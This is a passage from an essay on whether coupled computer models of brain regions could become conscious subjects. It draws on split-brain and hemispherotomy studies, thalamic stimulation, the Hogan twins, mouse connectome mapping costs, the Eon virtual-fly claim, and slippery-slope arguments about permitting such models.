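In *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in brain scans of 26 people who had had the operation. The default-mode network is a set of regions that become active together when people daydream or remember. In the eight isolated hemispheres that were intact enough to analyse, these regions still rose and fell together as they do in healthy people, but the usual opposition between the network and other parts of the cortex was weaker. Bauer's team regards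 activity in this network as necessary for consciousness but not proof of it, and the network can also persist during deep sleep, anaesthesia and coma.

Electrical recordings suggest the opposite. In *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025) recorded ten awake children before the operation and between about seven months and three years after it. Seven had lost the use of a whole hemisphere, and three had lost the use of a large part at the back. The team measured how steeply signal strength falls from slow rhythms to fast ones. It falls more steeply in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than in waking.

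After surgery, the disconnected cortex produced large waves at fewer than two per second. Its values lay between those of the two deeper stages of non-REM sleep in a comparison group of 44 children, and were outside the waking range in nine of the ten patients. The other hemisphere still looked awake, although it had lost the same links across the callosum. Colombo and colleagues therefore think the slowing comes mainly from losing input from beneath the cortex.

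They conclude that awareness in the isolated hemisphere is probably absent or reduced. That seems reasonable, but people sometimes have experiences during deep sleep. In one large survey, people in the deepest stage of sleep had no experience about 70 percent of the time. People with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, can also be awake and conscious while their brains produce strong slow waves. Two of the three researchers who raised the possibility of islands, Bayne and Seth, also worked on this study with Massimini, so the doubts about isolated hemispheres don't come from hostile critics.

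If a whole hemisphere of human cortex falls into a sleep-like state when isolated, even with its internal feedback intact, a model of one region may be a poor candidate for a subject. This could offer some support for the region-by-region rule. But a model can imitate the waking activity of a region that would lapse into slow waves if surgically isolated, because modellers give a simulated region a stand-in for its missing input, and a digital twin learns from the cortex of an awake animal.

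### Waking a brain without rewiring it

A change in activity can matter as much as a change in wiring. In *Deep brain stimulation of the thalamus restores signatures of consciousness* (2022), Tasserie, Uhrig and colleagues anaesthetised macaques and passed a current through electrodes in the central thalamus. The animals became aroused when the current was on and relapsed when it went off. The current also increased activity in the prefrontal, parietal and cingulate cortex.

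In *Neural effects of propofol-induced unconsciousness and its reversal using thalamic stimulation*, Bastos and colleagues made monkeys unconscious with propofol, then stimulated the thalamus with 180 pulses a second. They scored each monkey from 0 to 6 according to whether its eyes opened, its limbs moved more and it blinked at a puff of air. Without stimulation, the unconscious monkeys showed none of these signs. Another group had roused macaques with 50 pulses a second in the central lateral thalamus, according to *Brain state identification and neuromodulation to promote recovery of consciousness*.

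Opening the eyes and blinking are signs of being awake, but a monkey can't say whether it is also having experiences. Tasserie's team therefore also used sequences of sounds to look for brain responses linked to awareness. Stimulating a different part of the thalamus didn't wake the monkeys, which suggests the location matters. However, *A thalamic perspective of (un)consciousness in pharmacological and pathological states in humans* notes that the team had no recordings from the sound test while stimulating that other part.

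Redinbaugh, Afrasiabi and colleagues (2022), in *Thalamic deep brain stimulation paradigm to reduce consciousness*, note that deep brain stimulation can raise or lower consciousness depending on its target and settings. *Thalamus and consciousness* reviews animal experiments in which fast stimulation of the central lateral thalamus increased arousal, while slow stimulation stopped the animals in mid-behaviour.

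*A Century Searching for the Neurons Necessary for Wakefulness* describes cats that were awake and moving one to three days after researchers removed almost all of the thalamus, though their brain rhythms took at least ten days to look normal again. Being awake and moving is not the same as being conscious, but the result makes it harder to treat a thalamus model as the one component that a regulator has to forbid.

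In the macaques, the regions and their connections were the same under anaesthesia as a minute later, when the current was on. If the animals regained experience, whether a subject was present depended on what the connected regions were doing. The formula S(M₁, M₂, M₃, M₄, C) from the argument from assembly needs another term for this activity. A laboratory might switch the same four models, with the same links, between a sleep-like state and a waking one by changing a single background current.

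### Twins who share a bridge between their brains

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, born in Canada in 2006, are joined at the head, and a bridge of tissue connects one girl's thalamus to the other's. They are the closest natural case to coupling two brains. Susan Dominus described them in *The New York Times Magazine* in 2011. Their family told her that Tatiana, who disliked ketchup, had tried to scrape it off her tongue when only Krista was eating it. Doctors had also covered one twin's eyes, flashed a light into the other's, and recorded a response from the covered twin's brain.

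The doctors did not publish that result, and no controlled experiment on what the twins share seems to have appeared in a scientific journal since. Most of the evidence consists of family accounts, journalism and film. One better test would be to show a number to one twin and ask the other what it was, but the experimenters would have to rule out whispers and small movements. Twins who share part of a skull could cue each other at least as easily as the hemispheres of a split-brain patient can.

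If the accounts are right, a lifelong two-way connection has not merged the girls into one subject. They have different preferences and wills, and Dominus noticed that both said "I" rather than "we". But nobody has measured how much information the bridge carries, and it is unclear whether the girls share one experience of tasting ketchup or have two similar experiences with a common cause, like two televisions showing the same broadcast.

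### Turning up the dial

Suppose the fifth laboratory fits a dial to the links between two of its region models. At zero the links carry no signals, and at 100 they carry as much as the corresponding fibres in a living brain. An engineer turns the dial up in steps that each add the equivalent of one fibre, without changing the models. Suppose also that there is one subject at 100, which a functionalist might accept if the models are detailed enough. At zero there may be two subjects, if each model is already a subject, or there may be none. Either way, the number of subjects changes at some point between zero and 100.

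The number of subjects might change at a single step. IIT's exclusion postulate implies this, and there is also a more general argument for it. Even a faint pain is fully an experience, and it is hard to see what it would mean for there to be only sort of something it is like to be a creature. Philosophers such as Michael Antony and Jonathan Simon have argued on grounds like these that consciousness has no borderline cases. The difficulty is that one fibre in 250 million would then have to make the difference between one subject and two, or between one and none.

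That consequence may be easier to accept than it seems, because smooth changes in a network often have abrupt effects. Klatzmann's team simulated a monkey cortex in which ignition was abrupt in this way, though random noise helped determine whether it happened. If the number of subjects depended on a switch of this kind, it would vary from one run to the next over a range of dial settings. The probability of the change would rise across that range, so an engineer would find no exact setting at which it happens.

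Others think there is no exact point to find. When two towns grow toward each other, at some stage it is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong to call them one town, and nobody supposes that a hidden fact settles the matter. Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that consciousness can have borderline cases too. He suggests that people can't imagine one because anything they clearly imagine or remember is already a definite experience. This is a fair reply to the argument from imagination, though it leaves borderline experience mysterious. Borderline settings in the middle of the dial would not make the settings at either end unclear.

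The dial might instead change which experiences belong together. In an ordinary mind, someone who experiences a bell together with a flash, and an itch together with the same flash, also experiences the bell and the itch together. This would not hold in a partially unified mind. For example, a mood that depends on structures connected to both hemispheres could occur together with a visual experience that depends on the left hemisphere and with another that depends on the right, even though the two visual experiences do not occur together.

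In a partially unified mind, experiences A and C each occur together with B, such as a mood, but not with each other. This fits split-brain patients well, since the operation separates what they see but leaves much else in common. Thomas Nagel concluded in 1971 that no whole number of minds describes them properly. Critics object that there is no perspective from which to imagine a partially unified mind. Any perspective that includes A or C leaves out the other, so there seem to be two subjects with similar moods. Elizabeth Schechter, who has defended partial unity, replies that this may only mean that people with unified minds can't imagine a partially unified one. The two sides disagree about whether B is one experience or two, and no behavioural test so far can settle that.

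### Subjects inside subjects

All these answers assume that subjects don't overlap. In *Combining Minds* (2019), the philosopher Luke Roelofs argues that they can, and that a larger subject can have some of its experiences because its parts have them. Similarly, a single kitchen can belong to both a flat and the building that contains it. If experiences can belong to a part and a whole in this way, turning up the dial might add a third subject to the original two without ending either. Blackmon also arrived at overlapping subjects, but by rejecting IIT's exclusion postulate.

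Many people find it obvious that an experience can belong to only one subject. Roelofs has to explain why it seems obvious, and can point out that nobody has checked this directly. If subjects can share experiences, counting subjects would be a bad way for a regulator to measure harm, because a part and a whole that share one pain would count as two subjects in pain.

Hilary Putnam ruled such cases out. In the 1960s he proposed that being in pain is a matter of how a system is organised, and added the condition that nothing that feels pain can have parts that separately have the required organisation. He did not want his theory to imply that a swarm of bees could feel pain as a single creature. If the visual cortex model is already a subject, as it might be on Lamme's theory, a strict ban implies that no assembly containing it could be one. A laboratory could then avoid creating a larger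 subject by including a component that was already a subject.

"If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious," a 2015 paper by Schwitzgebel, further challenges such bans. Materialists, who hold that everything is physical, generally accept that rabbits are conscious and that aliens with very different bodies could be. Schwitzgebel describes aliens whose brains are spread among detachable limbs that exchange signals by light, and large woolly animals with millions of insects in their heads doing the work of neurons. If these creatures behaved as intelligently as people do, it would seem prejudiced to deny them experience because of where their parts were or what those parts were made of.

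The United States has hundreds of millions of parts that exchange enormous amounts of information. It takes in resources, monitors its own condition, responds to threats and negotiates with other countries. Schwitzgebel asks what more a materialist could reasonably require for it to be conscious. A quick reply is that no conscious subject can contain another, so the country can't be conscious because its citizens are.

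He thinks that materialists have little reason to accept the ban except that it avoids an unwelcome conclusion. The ban also has odd consequences. Suppose a tiny conscious creature replaced one of a person's neurons and passed on every signal exactly as the neuron had. The person would walk, talk and report experiences as before, but under a strict ban would no longer be conscious. Ned Block made a similar objection in 1978, imagining a person whose body gradually comes to consist of matter that tiny aliens operate from within.

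A materialist can resist the conclusion that the United States is conscious without banning nested subjects. Conversation carries only about 40 bits a second, and the country may lack the dense and rapid feedback that a workspace or a single complex requires, so its setting on the dial could be too low. Schwitzgebel can reply that people also exchange a great deal by sight, but much of what they see of one another has no effect on what the country does. The argument is therefore stronger against a ban on nested subjects than for a conscious nation. Coupled brain models are harder to dismiss on these grounds, because their links can be as fast and dense as a laboratory can make them.

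### From none to one

In nearly all the cases from surgery and medicine, the parts had already belonged to a conscious brain. The split and isolated hemispheres had spent years as parts of a person, and the anaesthetised macaques had been awake earlier. The Hogan twins' brains developed together, but each seems to support a subject. These cases can show that links unify or divide experience, but they don't show that links can produce experience from parts that have none, which premise 3 requires if premise 1 is true.

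Ordinary development goes from no subject to one. Fibres from the thalamus reach the human cortex roughly two-thirds of the way through pregnancy, and some researchers think that experience is impossible before then. But the regions are growing and changing while the links form, so nobody can tell how much of the result comes from the links. As Bekir and colleagues note, people born without a corpus callosum often have none of the disconnection that surgery to cut it causes in adults, probably because their brains developed other routes.

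A cleaner experiment would join complete parts that had never belonged to a brain. Researchers who fuse organoids into assembloids already do something close to this, and the fifth laboratory would do it in software, but neither has a way to recognise success. Colombo's measure of slow and fast rhythms is useful because other researchers had validated it on people in known states, such as waking, sleep and anaesthesia. A fused organoid can't report what it experiences, and a region model fitted to recordings from an awake animal would produce waking rhythms whether or not it had any experience.

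## From a cubic millimetre to the whole mouse cortex

To link biophysical simulations of its four regions the way a mouse's brain links them, the fifth laboratory would need to know which neurons in one region connect to which neurons in another. The table Hater's team used lists only whole regions. A connectome maps the individual neurons in a piece of nervous tissue and the synapses between them. The best-known connectome from a mouse covers about a cubic millimetre of visual cortex.

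### Recording, slicing and tracing one mouse's visual cortex

In 1979 Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, wrote that it was no use asking for "the exact wiring diagram for a cubic millimetre of brain tissue" along with the firing of all its neurons. In the mid-2010s a US intelligence agency, IARPA, funded a project to produce roughly that, hoping that brain circuits would suggest better methods of machine learning. The project, MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks), published its main results in April 2025. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes how three groups worked in turn on a single mouse.

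Neural activity had to be recorded first because mapping destroys the tissue. Researchers at Baylor College of Medicine showed the mouse film clips while it ran on a treadmill with its head held still. Its excitatory neurons contained a protein that glows when they are active, so the researchers could follow their activity with a microscope. In 14 scans over about a week, the team recorded an estimated 75,909 neurons in four visual areas.

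The Allen Institute then cut the same piece of cortex into 27,972 slices, each 40 nanometres thick. People watched the cutting machine in shifts around the clock for 12 days, because losing several slices in a row would break every fibre that crossed the gap. Five automated electron microscopes took about six months to photograph 26,652 of the slices, producing two petabytes (two million gigabytes) of images.

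At Princeton, software aligned the images and traced the outline of each neuron from one slice to the next. People then proofread some of the results and corrected the software's errors. The finished dataset contains more than 200,000 cells. According to the Allen Institute's *Scientists complete largest wiring diagram and functional map of the brain* (2025), about 120,000 are neurons, and the block holds 523 million synapses and four kilometres of axons, the thin fibres that carry a neuron's output.

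The Allen Institute reports seven years of work by more than 150 researchers, while Princeton University's *Scientists map the half-billion connections that allow mice to see* reports nine years. Neither announcement gives a total cost.

Bae and colleagues centred the block where the four visual areas meet, to include signals passing between areas in both directions. Lamme's theory places visual experience in this kind of feedback, and a modeller could now copy some of it synapse by synapse. But the map stops at the edges of the block. Many axons in the block come from cells outside it, and others leave for regions that nobody mapped in this animal.

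A second team could map a cubic millimetre of motor cortex in another mouse, but the cut fibres of the two blocks would not match. Maps of separate blocks can therefore improve the four models but leave the connections between them (C in the argument from assembly) almost as uncertain as before. To obtain C synapse by synapse, researchers have to map the regions and the fibres between them in one animal.

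### Why proofreading limits the size of a map

The tracing software sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces (a split error), and the neuron loses every synapse beyond the break. It also sometimes joins parts of two different neurons (a merge error), which gives a neuron connections that belong to another cell. Axons are especially easy to lose. An axon running straight through a millimetre of tissue crosses about 25,000 slices, so software that followed it correctly from one slice to the next 99.99 percent of the time would still go wrong two or three times.

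People have to find and fix these errors. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) reports that the first version of FlyWire, a complete connectome of a female fruit fly's brain, took 33 person-years of proofreading. A mouse brain has about 500 times as many neurons and about 6,500 times the volume, so it would take about 16,500 person-years at the same effort per neuron, or about 215,000 at the same effort per unit of volume. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimates that a whole mouse brain might need around 100,000 person-years with the technology of 2023.

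Automation is reducing the work of proofreading. *Autoproof* (2025) trained software to do parts of it, using corrections that people had already made. In a test on the male fruit fly's nervous system, the software provided 90 percent of the value of one proofreading method with less human effort. Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026), in *ConnectomeBench2*, released more than 716,000 expert decisions from mouse, human, zebrafish and fly connectomes so that others can train such software. They still describe proofreading as the step that limits the speed of the process.

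### The distance to the whole brain and to the cortex

The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience* says that an entire mouse brain is about 500 times larger than the MICrONS block. The block measured 1.3 by 0.87 by 0.82 millimetres in the living animal, or 0.93 cubic millimetres, and a mouse brain is about 500 cubic millimetres, so the ratio is closer to 540. The ratio of neurons is similar, at about 580, with 70 million in the brain and 120,000 in the block. Princeton's article describes the map as a thousandth of the whole brain, which seems too low.

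Mapping the whole cortex is a much nearer goal than mapping the whole brain. The Fugaku simulation uses nine million neurons for the whole mouse cortex. If that count is about right, the cortex has 75 times as many neurons as the block. Neurons are denser in the visual cortex than in most other areas, so the ratio by volume is probably higher, perhaps somewhat above 100. Mapping the cortex would therefore take about a fifth of the work of mapping the whole brain.

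Such a map would include one animal's visual, motor and prefrontal cortex and the direct fibres between them. It would not include the thalamus, so the loops that dendritic integration theory requires would be incomplete, as would the thalamic routes between cortical areas. A laboratory that wanted all four regions and their real connections would need to map more than the cortex, though still much less than the whole brain.

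### Estimates of what a whole mouse connectome would cost

Most later estimates start from a 2023 estimate by Wellcome, a British charity that funds medical research. According to Asimov Press, Wellcome estimated $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for proofreading. The imaging would need 20 electron microscopes running for about five years, or 100 microscope-years. At the speed of the MICrONS microscopes, it would take about 1,350 microscope-years, so Wellcome was assuming much faster microscopes.

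In *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024), Andrew Payne of the non-profit E11 Bio predicted that the cost could fall at least a hundredfold within five years. E11 Bio makes each neuron produce a random combination of protein tags, which serves as a barcode. Eighteen tags, each present or absent, give 2¹⁸, or 262,144, combinations. When an axon becomes too faint to follow, software can look across the gap for a nearby piece with the same barcode. A mouse has far more neurons than there are barcodes, but neighbouring neurons would seldom share one.

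The barcodes work with expansion microscopy, in which a swelling polymer enlarges the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can show its fine structure. Payne expects this to match the resolution and speed of electron microscopy at a tenth of the cost.

The Asimov Press essay concludes that researchers could map a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million if they also used PATHFINDER, Google's tracing software. PATHFINDER first identifies short segments of neurons and then works out which ones belong together. The essay reports that a person using it can proofread 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour.

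Google's own researchers are more cautious, and in *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping*, Januszewski and Rieger (2026) call reconstructing entire mammal brains "far out of reach". They trained PATHFINDER partly on artificial neuron shapes and reduced its errors by 4.4 percent, which they say would save 157 person-years of proofreading on a mouse brain. If the work is proportional to the number of errors, proofreading the whole brain would take about 3,600 person-years.

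| Estimate | Date | Cost or work for one mouse brain | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellcome | 2023 | Imaging $200–300 million; proofreading $7–21 billion | Up to 17 years |
| Payne, E11 Bio | December 2024 | At least 100 times cheaper than with electron microscopy, so roughly $80–220 million | 5 years |
| Asimov Press | After May 2025 | About $100 million | About 5 years |
| Januszewski and Rieger, Google | April 2026 | About 3,600 person-years of proofreading, calculated from their figures | None given |

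PATHFINDER alone would not bring the cost down to $100 million. At 67,200 cubic microns an hour, proofreading a whole mouse brain would take about 3,700 person-years of 2,000 hours each. Wellcome's figures imply at least $70,000 per person-year, so proofreading would cost about $260 million, not including microscopes. The barcodes would therefore have to remove more than half of the remaining proofreading, and nobody has shown that they can do this across a whole brain.

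Storage is another problem. Payne says keeping the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion, so a cheap project would have to process and compress them as they arrived. Estimates of the data volume vary widely. Wellcome's was about 500 petabytes. Marini (2024), in *Mouse brain research is helping us better understand human minds*, gives Google's as 20 to 30 petabytes, but the MICrONS block alone produced two petabytes.

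Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome cost $16,500 per neuron and that recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron. At $100 per neuron, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion, the lower end of Wellcome's range for proofreading. Mapping it for $100 million would require a cost of about $1.40 per neuron, even though mouse neurons are longer and harder to trace than those of a larval fish.

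None of these estimates comes from a disinterested party. Wellcome, which funds research, consulted leading figures in connectomics for its report, and some of them could expect to benefit from the investment in the field that it recommends. E11 Bio was looking for partners when Payne published his roadmap, and its case depends on barcodes replacing human proofreaders. The Asimov Press essay argues that brain emulation would be enormously valuable, and its writer had spent a year working on the subject. Google develops PATHFINDER, so its researchers have a reason to stress how much work better software could save. Their judgement that whole mammal brains are still far out of reach is more persuasive because they would gain from sounding optimistic.

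### Where the mouse projects stand in late 2026

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is funding the next stage through its BRAIN CONNECTS programme, which aims eventually to map the entire mouse brain at the level of synapses and the human brain more coarsely. Google Research puts the budget at $150 million for 11 projects. That is about 2 percent of Wellcome's lowest figure for proofreading one mouse brain, so unless costs fall dramatically, the programme can pay for better methods but not for the whole map.

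One of the projects covers the mouse hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation. Jeff Lichtman of Harvard University leads it, with partners including the Allen Institute, Princeton and Google. Google contributes computing and analysis but receives no NIH money. According to NIH's *BRAIN CONNECTS*, the team plans to image ten cubic millimetres, or about 2 percent of the brain. The grant runs from September 2023 to August 2028.

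The team appears not to have published the finished map yet. In *A connectomics milestone* (September 2026), Januszewski and Jain still listed mapping a portion of the mouse brain among future projects. They announced a map of the male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, which contain 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections, and called it the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. The fly project took a decade, and mapping a fly brain still takes years of human checking.

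The completed hippocampus map will include none of the four regions in the fifth laboratory's assembly, so it matters to that laboratory mainly as a test of method. The planned volume is about 11 times that of the MICrONS block, and the whole cortex is roughly ten times larger than the planned volume. If tools could handle ten cubic millimetres without a very large team of proofreaders, mapping the cortex would look like an expensive but ordinary project. At PATHFINDER's reported speed, proofreading 100 cubic millimetres would take about 750 person-years, which a team of 150 could finish in five years.

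Not everyone in the field wants to make the largest possible map. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) reports that Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the 21 million images behind FlyWire, now plans to make smaller maps for comparison, at the request of researchers who lack the equipment. Many such maps could reveal how brains differ in disease, but they would do little to join distant regions.

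A different method could eventually avoid tracing. According to Technology Networks' *RNA Barcoding Technique Maps Brain Circuits*, Boxuan Zhao's group at the University of Illinois labels each neuron with an RNA barcode that travels to its synapses. The researchers then separate the synapses from the tissue and read which two barcodes occur together at each one. They have mapped more than 1,000 neurons in a circuit that connects two regions of the mouse brain. Zhao hopes to map the whole brain, but going from 1,000 neurons to 70 million is a very large step. Because the method doesn't rely on following axons, it could supply the links between regions that maps of separate blocks leave out.

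### What a connectome leaves out

Andreas Tolias, one of the leaders of MICrONS, told Princeton that "the connectome is not necessarily the neural code". A connectome lists connections, so anyone who wants to run it has to add rules for how each neuron responds to the signals it receives. Modellers usually start with a matrix A, in which Aᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i. As Mineault explains, this number does not determine how strongly one neuron affects another. Ten weak synapses may deliver less current than three strong ones. The matrix also leaves out how long each signal takes.

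Cell properties are missing too. Two neurons with identical connections can respond differently if one has more of a certain ion channel, a protein that lets charged particles through the cell's membrane. Electron microscope images contain little information about ion channels, the receptors at each synapse or even which chemical a neuron releases. In Klatzmann's simulated monkey cortex, the mix of receptors helped determine whether activity ignited.

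Hormones and neuromodulators change how the same wiring behaves. A hungry fly and a well-fed one respond differently to sugar, although their connections are nearly the same. A map of dead tissue doesn't record how the levels of these chemicals rose and fell.

The map also shows the connections only as they were when the animal died. A mouse's synapses change as it learns, so a model needs rules for those changes to keep learning. Researchers can sometimes work out these rules by combining a map with other evidence. Januszewski and Jain describe a study in which researchers did this for one part of the elephantnose fish's hindbrain.

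Recordings from the same animal can supply some of the missing information, which is why MICrONS recorded its neurons before slicing the tissue, but such datasets are rare. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers can record about a million cortical neurons in a mouse, and they expect single-cell recordings to remain incomplete even as maps of larger brains become feasible. A whole-cortex connectome might therefore be finished well before anyone has the measurements needed to simulate it accurately.

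### How far wiring alone goes in a fly

The fruit fly is the best test of how much a map can do, because several complete connectomes exist. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned FlyWire into a running model of about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections. They used one simple design for every neuron. Each neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses the total through leakage, and fires when the total passes a threshold. The strength of each connection is

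wᵢⱼ = k × Aᵢⱼ

Here Aᵢⱼ is the number of synapses, negative if the sending neuron is inhibitory, and k is a constant that the team adjusted by trial and error. The same k applies to every connection in the brain.

The model does surprisingly well given how much it leaves out. When the team activated its sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to neurons that real flies need to start feeding. Activating touch neurons on the antennae led to activity associated with grooming. Wiring alone was therefore enough to predict parts of two simple behaviours, but the model did not reproduce learning, hunger or the choice between feeding and fleeing.

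Another group, led by Janne Lappalainen, modelled 64 types of cell in the fly's visual system. They took the connections between cells from the connectome and trained the network on a visual task to find values that the connectome couldn't supply. Together, the wiring and the training enabled the model to predict neural activity across the system that detects motion.

These results may not carry over to mice. Mineault points out that fly brains are wired much alike and that this wiring accounts for a lot of what flies do, whereas learning shapes much of what the mammalian cortex does. Work on the roundworm is another reason for caution. The worm has only about 300 neurons, and researchers published its connectome in 1986, yet Zanichelli's team could report in 2025 only that models reproduce specific behaviours.

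### The fly that nobody uploaded

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming and feeding. According to Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, the company's chief executive appeared to confirm on X that it had uploaded a fruit fly, and the claim drew millions of views. Futurism repeated the claim in its headline, *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*.

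The company's technical account does not support it. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the work as joining parts that other researchers had already published: Shiu's brain model, Lappalainen's visual model and a simulated body called NeuroMechFly. Shiu now works at Eon. The brain and body models exchange information every 15 milliseconds. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, but Eon used only a handful. The team set by hand how strongly each one affects the body. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, moved the legs.

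The virtual fly is a working example of what the fifth laboratory does, and it shows that a link between models can have little effect. Eon fed the visual model's output into the brain model, but the company calls the resulting activity somewhat "decorative" because it hardly affects the fly's behaviour. An official who looked only at the diagram would still count vision as part of the assembly.

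Futurism also reported that Shiu's earlier model predicted the simulated fly's motor behaviour with 95 percent accuracy, which can't be right because the 2024 model had no body and so no movements to predict. The passage Futurism quotes from the paper is about which neurons respond to tastes and which are needed to start feeding.

Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington tested how much can be inferred from a simulated fly's ability to walk. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that they connected a simulated worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and trained the combination to walk. Worms have no legs, but the combination learned to turn the worm network's activity into steps. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus said that a random network connected to the body in this way might also produce a walking fly. A fair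 test would compare the real connectome with a scrambled one, but Eon had not published enough detail for others to do this. Shiu told The Transmitter that the model is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

Better evidence would include activity that nobody trained the model to produce. The forum essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* suggests looking for the fly's internal compass, a ring of neurons in which a patch of activity moves as the animal turns. It also raises the question of how the model controlled a body without a simulated nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. The male fly connectome now includes a map of the nerve cord, and after its release people posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault checked the projects whose code he could find and concluded that most do not run a full loop from sensing to movement. The maker of a virtual fly that plays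 the rhythm game Beat Saber admitted that it had learned only one track and made little use of its visual input.

Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Just making the map would take about five years, even under the optimistic $100 million estimate. To finish in two years, Eon would almost certainly have to fill in most of the mouse's wiring from averages and guesses.

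## Whether region-by-region rules are a slippery slope

Nobody can yet build a faithful mouse cortex from a map of its wiring. Objecting to today's region models because of what they might lead to is therefore a slippery slope argument, which opposes an acceptable first step because of an unacceptable end. Logic textbooks often list such arguments as fallacies, but some are sensible. *The Basic Slippery Slope Argument*, by the philosopher Douglas Walton (2015), gives the example of a father who tells his daughter not to try heroin even once.

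Walton thinks that in a real slippery slope, the person taking the steps can stop at first but loses that ability somewhere in a grey zone, and can't know in advance where. Something also has to push her along, as pleasure does early in an addiction and withdrawal does later. Without these elements, the argument is only a prediction that an action will have bad consequences.

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the law professor Eugene Volokh defines a slope more loosely, as any case where a decision you might like makes it materially more likely that other people will later make one you oppose. By this definition, even if a regulator can draw a clear line between a region model and an assembly, later officials, judges and voters also have to draw it in the same place.

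Walton sorts slopes by what drives them: causes, precedents, vague concepts or a mixture of all three.

### When one region makes the next one cheaper

The causal form of the argument, applied to brain models, has four premises:

1. Work on one permitted region produces data, software and skilled people.
2. These make it cheaper to model the next region and couple it to the first.
3. When a step is cheaper, laboratories are more likely to take it and officials are more likely to allow it.
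4. Nobody will stop the sequence before it produces an assembly that is a subject.

Hardly anyone would dispute premise 1. Premise 2 holds for some tools but is doubtful for others. Software that traces neurons in the visual cortex should also help to trace them in the motor cortex, and a program like Arbor-TVB can couple any region that its users choose to model in detail. Digital twins transfer less well, because the shared core from Wang's team was trained only on how the visual cortex responds to video. A laboratory that moved on to the prefrontal cortex would have to start almost from scratch.

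Volokh supports something like premise 3 with an imaginary vote on street cameras. Of the voters, 20 percent oppose all cameras, 20 percent want cameras without face recognition, and 60 percent want cameras with it. In each of the last two groups, three voters in ten think the equipment costs too much. Cameras with face recognition would therefore get 42 percent of the vote and fail, while plain cameras would get 56 percent and pass. Once the cameras are up, adding face recognition costs nothing extra in his example, so all of its supporters can vote for it, and it passes with 60 percent without anyone changing their mind about privacy.

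A funding agency could slide in the same way. Its panel might reject a four-region assembly as too expensive, although most members have no ethical objection to it. Once the agency has paid for four separate region models, only the coupling is left to pay for. The few members with ethical objections then lose the support of colleagues who objected only to the price.

Volokh advises people to ask what information, tools, experience and legal powers a decision would provide, and what each would make easier later. His example of information is a gun register, which police could use to decide which houses to search if a ban followed, even though registration itself leaves people with their guns. Similarly, a connectome of the whole mouse cortex would be a harmless file, but it would make coupling cortical models easier later.

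Small steps also attract little attention. Volokh observes that voters and legislators tend to leave minor changes to experts, and that reporters lose interest by the sixth or seventh change in a series. A permit for the first detailed model of the visual cortex might make the news, but a permit for the ninth region probably wouldn't, even if that region mattered more.

Premise 4 is much weaker, because a first step can also provoke resistance. Gun registration might energise gun owners, and a disturbing assembly might lead to stricter rules. It is hard to learn from history which effect is stronger. Confiscation followed registration in England, New York City and Australia, but Volokh admits that nobody can be sure registration helped cause it.

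Permits also don't seem to involve the loss of control that Walton describes, since an official can refuse the fifth permit as easily as the fourth. Once laboratories have published their models, however, no official can recall the copies, and anyone with enough computing power can try to combine them. An official who approves one more model can't know whether a later assembly will need it. The causal argument is therefore strongest where laboratories publish everything.

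### How a chain of likely steps adds up

A chain of likely steps can still be fairly unlikely to reach its end. Suppose that a lifelike four-region assembly has five requirements: good models of the regions, a map of the fibres between them, working two-way links, settings that keep the whole stable, and enough computing power. Suppose also that each has a 90 percent chance of being met, independently of the others. The chance of meeting all five is

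0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

or 59 percent. With ten such requirements it would be 35 percent.

The requirements are probably not independent, since one generous funder or one budget cut could affect all five. If they always succeeded or failed together, the chance of meeting all five would be 90 percent. If no two could fail together, perhaps because the money saved when one failed would ensure the others were met, the five 10 percent risks would add up to 50 percent, leaving a 50 percent chance of success. The same five estimates are therefore compatible with any overall chance of success from 50 to 90 percent.

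People can also estimate each step on the assumption that all the earlier ones have happened. Multiplying the estimates is then always correct, but they may change from step to step. If each success made the next step easier and the chances rose from 90 to 92, 94, 96 and 98 percent, the chance of all five steps happening would be about 73 percent. If opposition grew and the chances fell from 90 to 80, 70, 60 and 50 percent, it would be about 15 percent. Rizzo and Whitman (2003), in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, therefore claim only that accepting one argument makes the next more likely to succeed, not that it makes the next inevitable.

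Anyone deciding on a permit also needs to know what would happen without it. If laboratories abroad would build the same assembly anyway, refusing every permit might lower the chance of it being built only from 59 to 55 percent. The permits would then add four percentage points, which is a much weaker reason to refuse them.

### A map, a running cortex or a subject

Extending brain mapping from a cubic millimetre toward the whole mouse cortex would, by itself, produce only a map. Simulating the cortex would also require measurements that no map contains, and the simulation would have experiences only if some theory that allows software to have them is true.

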